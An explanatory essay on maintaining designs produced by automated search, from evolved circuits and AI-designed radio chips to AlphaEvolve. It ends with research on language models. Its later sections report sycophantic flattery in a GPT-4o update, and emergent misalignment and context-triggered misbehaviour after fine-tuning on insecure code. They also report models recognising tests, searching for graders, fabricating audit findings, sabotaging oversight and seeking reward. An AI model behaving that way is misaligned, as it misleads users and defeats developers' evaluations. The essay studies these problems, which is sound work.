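Engineers can leave the design of a circuit or program to an automatic process, much as developers of language models do once they have set up a training run. The engineers write a test that scores any candidate, and a computer generates, scores and modifies candidates until one does well enough. Whoever maintains the result later needs to know which parts they can safely change. How well they can tell depends partly on what the search produces, which may be one finished design, a surrogate model covering many designs, or a rule that people can read.

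### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described an early case in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconnect by writing new bits to its memory. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

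Telling the two tones apart would be easy with a clock to time the signal. Thompson provided only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, with no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts within 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long.

Specifying the cells and their connections takes 1,800 bits, so there are 2^1800, or about 10^542, possible settings. Thompson searched them with a genetic algorithm:

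1. The computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage.
3. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones.
4. It copied the best string into the next generation unchanged, and made the other 49 by recombining the better strings and flipping a few bits at random.

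The score had to reward very small improvements. Earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output counted as high or low, had failed. The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input, and after 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

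To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values one after another, leaving each that way if the circuit still worked. This is parameter variation applied to the inside of a device. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding one such cell constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

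His procedure could also miss damage that built up gradually. Holding any one of certain cells constant lowered the score by too little for the tests to detect, but the damage was obvious once the program had held them all constant. This matters for maintenance, because changes that each pass a test can together cause a failure. The FDA guards against a similar problem by comparing new devices with the version it first authorised, not with an updated one.

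The circuit worked throughout the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and the output began to flicker for the higher tone. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for the lower one. When he loaded the design into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent.

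### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later studied the circuit in more detail and found that its main loops settle into fixed states within 20 billionths of a second after the input goes high, and stay there until the input goes low again. The circuit then sets its output correctly within 200 billionths of a second, depending on whether the input had been high for 50 or 500 millionths of a second. Something must have stored how long the input was high, but they could find no activity in the circuit during that time.

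The researchers ruled out undetected short pulses circulating in the circuit and the chip heating itself as explanations. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon.

They could explain what happens next. One part of the circuit begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the unknown stored state, and the rest converts this oscillation into a steady output. The unwired cells lie beside these signals' paths and affect their timing.

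A circuit with feedback can work normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, which a five-second test would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell used this partial explanation to conclude that such a change was very unlikely here, because the circuit returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high.

A maintainer could therefore make a few changes with some confidence. At about 31 °C, every frequency tested above 4,500 cycles a second gave a steady 5 volts and every one below 1,600 gave 0 volts, so the tones could change considerably without affecting the output. The maintainer could also hold the 68 unneeded cells constant, but could not assume that another circuit could use them, because Thompson had tested them only at constant values and active cells might disturb their neighbours.

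Replacing the chip would also be risky, because the design worked less well on a second chip of the same type. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* notes that engineers now use such small differences between chips to identify individual ones, but that evolved hardware has no mainstream use.

### Radio chips designed with deep learning

The radio chips in phones and car radars contain tiny metal structures that filter signals and pass them between transistors. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers normally start from a familiar structure and adjust its dimensions, often through slow parameter sweeps. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the structure's area into a grid and has a program choose which squares contain metal. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2^400, or about 10^120, layouts.

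The program looks for a layout with the right scattering parameters, which describe what happens to a wave sent into one of the structure's connections. If there are two connections, S₁₁ describes the reflected wave and S₂₁ the transmitted one. Squaring their sizes gives the shares of the power, and since a piece of metal cannot create energy,

|S₁₁|² + |S₂₁|² ≤ 1

If |S₁₁| is 0.3 and |S₂₁| is 0.9, the structure reflects 9 percent of the power and transmits 81 percent. The remaining 10 percent turns into heat or escapes as radiation. These values change with frequency, so the layout has to work across a whole band.

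A computer can calculate the scattering parameters from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, but too slowly to search many thousands of layouts. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues published a faster method using a surrogate model. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, they trained neural networks to predict a layout's electrical response, then used an evolutionary algorithm to propose layouts and the networks to score them. A design took about 6 minutes instead of 21 days, and the manufactured chips performed much as predicted.

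Testing real chips was important because a search can pick a layout that the surrogate has scored too highly. If every predicted score is slightly wrong, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate. A full simulation of the chosen layout can catch this error before anyone pays for a chip.

The group has also used similar methods to design complete amplifiers. *IMS Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024) describes one that amplifies signals from 23.6 to 37.3 gigahertz, a very wide band. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* (2025) covers amplifiers that operate between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

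Reports from 2026 differ on how good the results are. Electronics For You reports that the layouts matched those of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarising an article by Sengupta, says that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Both could be true if only some of the prototypes beat the best circuits.

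In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sengupta said of the layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

### Checking a design and inventing one

Theory still applies to these unintuitive layouts, since Maxwell's equations hold for a random-looking pattern of metal just as they do for a neat coil. An engineer who wants to remove one square can simulate the new layout to see how its scattering parameters change before building it.

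A theory can be good enough to check a design without being much help in inventing one. Maxwell's equations give the response of any layout, but no general formula gives a layout from a desired response. The search therefore checks a great many candidate layouts.

Durand and Lesley were in a weaker position, because blade element theory could not predict a propeller's performance accurately enough even when they knew its shape. Thompson's circuit is even harder to predict from theory. He pointed out that designing it on paper would require equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon involved, and the simulation he and Layzell tried did not work.

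A Princeton engineer who doesn't understand a layout has to calculate the effect of each change to it. Someone who understands a coil knows that adding a turn will increase its inductance, and can choose a sensible change without calculating everything. A 400-square grid allows 400 changes to one square and 79,800 changes to two. Simulating all the two-square changes at five minutes each would take 277 days. A surrogate model could rank them quickly and leave only the most promising for full simulation, provided it is accurate for layouts like these.

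The engineer also has to simulate enough of the chip. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* stresses that the metal structures and the circuits around them are strongly coupled. A change that improves a filter on its own could therefore make the amplifier worse. A simulation that solves Maxwell's equations but leaves out the transistors cannot show this effect.

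Some searches produce no surrogate model. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design radio chips with up to seven layers of metal. Their program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes a small piece of metal, and runs a full simulation. It keeps the change if performance improves and otherwise undoes it. A chip factory has made the resulting designs, but neither researcher can explain why they work so well.

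Chenna calculated that one component could have 10^324 layouts and that producing enough training data for a neural network would take several decades. Gruet concludes that no dataset will ever be large enough. This does not follow from the number of layouts, because a surrogate model can interpolate between examples without training on every layout. In the same month, Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, used a diffusion model, an AI model that learns from examples, to design multi-layer radio parts.

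### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

A search through computer programs can produce something much easier to maintain. AlphaEvolve, a system built by Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to code. A programmer marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies code to score the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The language models receive earlier programs with their scores and suggest edits. The system runs the edited programs and keeps the promising ones as starting points for further edits.

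Google used an early version to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of memory, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. For each job, Borg finds the machines that could run it and uses a rule to help rank them. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

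score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The machine with the highest score ranks first. The two ratios add up to at least 2, and they reach that minimum when c equals m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use equal shares of both resources. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
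|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.50 | 0.125 | −4.88 |
| C | 2 | 8 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |

Machine A ranks first. Machine B ranks last because two such jobs would use all its cores and leave 48 gigabytes of memory unusable. Machine C would be an exact fit, but the rule still ranks it well behind A.

A maintainer can work out how an edit would affect individual decisions. For example, halving the weight of the two ratios would change the scores to −1.50, −2.75 and −3.00, and B would overtake C. The maintainer can also see that the formula is undefined for a job that needs no processor capacity, because it would divide by zero. But the maintainer cannot tell from the formula how much capacity an edit would save across all the data centres. That depends on which jobs arrive later, so the maintainer would have to test the edit in a simulator.

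Novikov and colleagues developed the original rule on past records of jobs and machines, then tested it on recent records that the search had not used. After Google introduced it throughout the company, measurements confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind reported in its public announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the rule had been in use for over a year.

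Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the decisions. Novikov and colleagues write that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. A mistake in the rule could waste a lot of capacity, but it could not assign a job to a machine without enough memory, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

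### Programs and circuits with a separate check

Some of AlphaEvolve's other designs are harder to understand, and Google relied on separate checks before using them. In 2025 the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Unlike Thompson's circuit, this one follows the rules of digital logic, so engineers can check whether the old and new versions always give the same answer. They could try all 65,536 combinations of two 8-bit inputs, but two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, so they would need a logical proof.

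AlphaEvolve also sped up code that a compiler had generated for part of a language model. During the search, the system compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which random tests alone could not establish.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company had put another of the system's proposals into its next generation of AI chips. The proposal was a circuit that the company's chief scientist called "counterintuitive yet efficient". Engineers can modify such a circuit and check the new version's logic without knowing why the design is efficient, but they would still have to measure its speed and power use.

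The same report describes a change to Spanner, Google's large database. Databases of this type save new data in separate files and merge them later, which rewrites some of the data. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging, which cut the amount written to storage for each request by 20 percent. In general, a database that merges less often writes less but may have to search more files, so a maintainer who adjusts these rules should measure reading speed as well as writing.

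*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for faster code for computing with encrypted data. The search kept only high-scoring programs that also gave correct results. As with other software, how much these checks can establish depends on the tests used.

### Searching again instead of editing

If an engineer can't predict the effect of an edit, it may be easier to run the search again under the new conditions. Thompson did this after moving his circuit to another part of the chip. Another circuit in his final population already scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each took about seven hours in total, compared with more than two weeks for the original search. He could do this only because he had kept the other circuits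 and the equipment for scoring them.

Engineers can also use machine search to change a design gradually. *Algorithmic Design of Nonintuitive On-Chip Multilayered Passive Networks* describes an algorithm that shrinks a radio-chip layout in small steps with very little loss of performance. The same work produced clearly different layouts that performed almost identically. An engineer who repeats a search may therefore get a design that looks nothing like the old one, and cannot assume that the two will behave alike in conditions the score doesn't cover.

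Thompson's proposed remedy was to score each circuit during the search on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The search would favour circuits that worked in all these conditions, though he could not test every combination. *End-to-End AI and Transfer Learning-Based Power Amplifier Synthesis* (2026) uses surrogate models to account for the same three kinds of variation in modern amplifiers, so that designers need fewer computationally intensive simulations.

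## Two changes to language models whose effects were not being measured

To change a chatbot's behavior, its developer has to train the model further and test the result, whereas the maintainer of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule can edit a single readable line. The tests cover only what somebody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions, although most of the tests had looked good. In the same year, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

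### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Staff tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, combined them in one model and evaluated that model for release. The model first learned from examples of ideal responses. Then, during reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored its responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight given to each signal affected how the trained model behaved.

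The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Before release, the combined model went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
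| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test (old and new versions compared on a small group of users) | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it felt slightly off |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' doubts alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

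The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a user's message, to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

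### What the tests left out

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process. The expert testers were not looking for sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

The A/B test could not make up for this, because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had also trained the model on. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge their responses instead of improving the responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first account, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is brilliant and press thumbs-up long before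 finding out how it turns out.

OpenAI also thinks the changes interacted. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while each of two new signals scores the candid answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

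| Weights | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Main 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid answer stays ahead when either new signal is added alone but falls behind when both are added, so testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem.

But OpenAI also tested the combined model. An evaluation that scored flattery in that model could have caught the problem even if nobody had foreseen the interaction, so the missing measurement mattered more than the order of the tests. The company's explanation is only an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without one of the changes to see whether the flattery went away.

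OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also planned to let some users try updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and its two accounts describe rolling back only one. This is some evidence that the tests usually worked, though they could have missed a less obvious side effect.

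### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In the insecure-code experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code that had a security weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the users never asked for insecure code and the answers never warned about it.

The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, and this one did so in ways that went far beyond its training examples.

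To find the cause, they trained the model on two control sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither set appeared to produce the effect, which suggests that the model was learning from the deception as well as from the code.

The questions were open-ended, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. The best-known result is that 20 percent of answers to eight questions were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose those eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model gives misaligned answers across varied questions, and it is still far too high for a model that people rely on.

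A company that had trained this model to write code would probably have tested the code it wrote, but would have had little reason to ask it about wishes or dinner guests.

### How widely the effect occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models that anyone can download. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another language model rate the endings from 0 to 10. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while a version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

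GPT-4o again became misaligned. Each of the other 12 models had two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in only one run. The two that became misaligned both times were very large, with more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who checked for the problem on a small model, as developers do when fitting scaling laws, could therefore miss it.

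Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models during training and found that they usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In one 40-step run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 and still showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance.

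Stopping early is a practical remedy, but each run has to be tested, because the last safe step varied from 8 to 36. In two runs of the same model, Qwen3-235B, it was 24 and 12. Stopping early avoided the misalignment that the standard questions measured, but not all misalignment. When the questions were deliberately hostile, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

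### Misalignment that depends on the question

Two other obvious remedies are to mix the bad examples with good ones, or to train on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that both can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the eight standard questions in two ways. One version added an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text, which made the question look slightly like the training data.

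| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Even the model trained on 90 percent insecure code looked safe when asked plain questions. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code gave a similar result.

The trigger can be a harmless topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

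One of the original controls, the insecure code that users had requested for education, also turned out to have an effect that had not been apparent. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a later model, GPT-4.1, on this code, it became significantly misaligned on test questions that mentioned an educational purpose.

These effects are interactions between the training data and the wording of the question. Durand could find the interaction between blade width and camber because he had tested every combination of his five features. Nobody can list all the ways a user might word a question, so finding no problem on standard questions is little evidence that there will be none on others.

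### A feature inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They worked at OpenAI and could examine GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes each token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few simpler parts:

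h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z gives the strength of its feature. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, nearly all of which had zero strength for any given token. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

The search for relevant features had three steps.

1. They ran the same 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features with large increases in strength.
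2. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's activations, replacing h with h + αd, and checked whether its answers became misaligned. This is called steering.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect that left the answers coherent, and subtracted them from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment faded.

In ordinary text, the most notable feature was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

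Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, because doing so makes the model more likely to write such code. The same character also gives bad advice about money and medicine, which would explain how training on one narrow task could have such broad effects.

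Their other experiments fit this account. Training on bad advice about health, law or car repair also caused misalignment. So did reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and has no examples of malicious writing to copy. Some models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the account further by extracting persona directions before anyone has made a misaligned model, which makes it more likely that the directions cause misalignment and don't just describe it.

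### What the partial mechanism made possible

The toxic persona feature gave an earlier warning of misalignment than the questions did. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. Models trained on code gave misaligned answers only when 75 percent of the examples were bad, and models trained on health advice only when 25 percent were. The feature had already risen substantially at 5 percent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

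This may have been more than an early warning. In Dubiński's results, a model trained on a mixture with only 5 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers when asked for them in Python format. Wang's models may likewise have already been misaligned in situations that the standard questions did not cover. This is a guess, because nobody has tested it on the same models.

The toxic persona feature also became stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, even though the model scored zero on the main misalignment test. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

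Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Training it on correct health advice worked almost as well. These repairs depended less on understanding the mechanism, since a developer could have tried them without knowing about the feature. The repair may be incomplete despite that result, because Dubiński's models still misbehaved in Python format after 10,000 good examples. However, those examples were ordinary conversations, and secure code may work better because it is closer to the original bad data.

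Wang and colleagues warn that theirs was an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that produced it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they used only the training data, without the misalignment questions, the persona features still ranked among the 100 largest increases. But they needed the questions to confirm which features affected behaviour. A developer who had not thought of sycophancy would still have to recognise its feature in a long list.

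Other researchers are trying to get similar information sooner or with fewer resources. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used simple tools to identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning from changes in its activations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Predicting effects before fine-tuning is closer to what an engineer wants from a theory, though the developer still has to choose the questions.

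### Tests that a model can recognise

Measuring a propeller in a wind tunnel does not change how it responds to the air. A language model, however, may behave differently than it would with a real user if something in the test's text suggests an evaluation.

Researchers have found that recent models can sometimes tell an evaluation from real use. Bronson Schoen, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writes that models sometimes reason about who or what will grade their work, and even search for the grader. He thinks they do this to varying degrees in many situations, with no strict line between graded and ungraded ones. A model may do this only to find out what counts as a correct answer, without intending to deceive, but the test results can still mislead the developer.

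Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of situations that look real and never in those that look like tests. If 90 percent of a developer's test questions look like tests, the measured rate will be 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Asking ten times as many questions of the same kind would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not bring it closer to 5 percent.

Durand and Lesley also faced a gap between test and use, but it was fairly regular, and they could measure it by flying the same propellers. A model's response to signs of testing, by contrast, could change with every round of training. Developers can make their tests more realistic, look at internal features, or watch what happens in real use. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI acted on signs from the first two days of real use, after earlier doubts had not led it to act.

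Developers now test for a much wider range of behaviour than they did in early 2025. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that leading companies increasingly use automated audits before release, in which one language model prompts another across many scenarios and looks for unexpected behaviour. These audits help catch outputs that nobody thought to list, but the scenarios are often unrealistic, and the audits largely fail on models deliberately trained to resist them.

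Rosu and Wang tried to train a better auditor and ran into the same problem OpenAI had with its thumbs-up signal. When they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, it learned to make them up. They got better results by having a judge compare two audits of the same model, and by including harmless models so that false alarms would count against the auditor. A small model trained this way matched a much larger one overall.

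### Predicting how traits spread

Even a perfect evaluation describes only the current model. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason for making evaluations Apollo's second priority, because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo's researchers now also want to know why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common.

A formula from evolutionary biology provides a starting point. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that answer. The average level of the trait then changes by

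change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. This is the main part of the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits under natural selection. The trait can spread without earning any reward itself, provided that it often occurs in answers that do.

For example, suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that include a hint from the user, and training rewards only correct answers. The model follows the hint half the time. It is right 90 percent of the time when it follows the hint and 40 percent of the time when it doesn't, so 65 percent of its answers are correct. If one training step makes every correct answer 10 percent more likely, every wrong answer must become about 19 percent less likely to keep the total probability at 100 percent. Answers that follow the hint then become 7 percent more likely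 on average, so their share rises from 50 to about 53.6 percent, even though training didn't reward agreement with the user.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a model with half a billion parameters. They varied how often the hints in training were correct, from 10 to 90 percent, and measured how much wrong hints influenced the model's answers to 512 test questions. When the training hints were correct at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. The equation closely matched the measured changes throughout training.

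The equation explains where a change came from but does not predict the next one, because calculating ω requires the model from after the training step as well as the one from before. For a trait that depends only on the text of the answer, the equation is also true by definition, so a match is expected.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an actual forecast, made before reinforcement learning begins. It uses two measurements, how common a behaviour already is and how much better than average the reward function scores it. The same approach gives the rate at which the reward R itself should rise:

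dR/dt = κησ_R

Here σ_R is the spread of rewards among answers to the same question, and κη is a constant for the training method. Once all the answers score about the same, training can no longer favor some over others. The developers got the constant from a single run and compared predicted with actual gains across 318 runs. They then used the predictions to choose filters and changes to the reward that reduced unwanted behaviors, such as needless formatting. The constant still comes from an experiment, like the allowances Weick added to blade element theory.

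Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* aims at a more general theory. Teun van der Weij and colleagues published it on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They want to replace the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject with measurements, so that developers can address the causes of bad traits instead of the symptoms.

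One prediction is that, with the amount of computing fixed, a greater variety of training tasks should favour strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training steps, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 100 steps in which to grow if there are ten kinds, but only ten steps if there are 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000 steps either way. *Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety made reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

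Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. A single failed replication on a different model does not refute the result, but it shows that this kind of training does not always produce reward-seeking.

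Such theories could help with side effects like those of the GPT-4o update, because a developer could score existing answers for many traits before training and estimate which traits would grow. Somebody would still have to think of including sycophancy among those traits. The methods also depend on a trait appearing in the sampled answers, so they give little warning of behaviour that is absent or extremely rare at the start. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a method closer to parameter variation. They varied the training of simpler AI agents in more than 100 ways, observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and used the results to build a model that predicts behaviour in new environments.

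Good traits can spread beyond their training tasks too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education. The trained models improved on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended to areas outside the training and persisted when users tried to undermine them.

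## When a performance map is enough to change a system safely

A drug company can change the speed of a powder blender within its approved design space without knowing why the new speed works. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after extensive tests but had to withdraw it within days. Neither company had a theory that could predict the result, so the lack of a theory does not by itself explain why the blender change is safe and the GPT-4o update was not.

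The case for relying on a performance map is a short argument:

1. The map gives the correct result of the proposed change for every output that matters, under the conditions of use.
2. All these results are acceptable, and they include the intended effect.
3. The change is therefore safe.

The argument that a performance map is enough here is valid because its premises include everything a safe change requires. An explanation of why the system performs as it does might help with the next design, but it could not make this change safer.

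The dispute is over whether an engineer can have good reason to believe the first premise. A company with a blender often can, because it has two settings to vary and can measure the quality of the blend directly. A designer who picks a propeller from Durand's charts for an aircraft with moderate tip speeds can too. In other cases the map was incomplete. NACA had tested its cowling in front of a fuselage but not under a wing, and Caltech had tested Davis's wing smooth but not rough. Thompson had evolved his circuit on a single chip. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same warm-up for models of very different sizes, and OpenAI had not measured sycophancy.

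### Too many combinations

A design with 20 features, each with two possible settings, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions. At 12 experiments an hour, the rate of Karpathy's *autoresearch* program, testing them all would take ten years.

An engineer can save nearly all this work by assuming that only single features and pairs affect the result. Let each x be 0 if a feature keeps its current setting and 1 if it changes. The performance is then

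y = b₀ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where b₀ is the current performance, each bᵢ is the effect of changing one feature, and each bᵢⱼ is the interaction between two. There are 20 single effects and 190 pairs, so 211 tests are enough to find every number in the formula, apart from measurement error.

| What can affect the result | Tests needed | Time at 12 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 21 | under 2 hours |
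| Single features and pairs | 211 | 18 hours |
| Single features, pairs and groups of three | 1,351 | 5 days |
| Any combination | 1,048,576 | 10 years |

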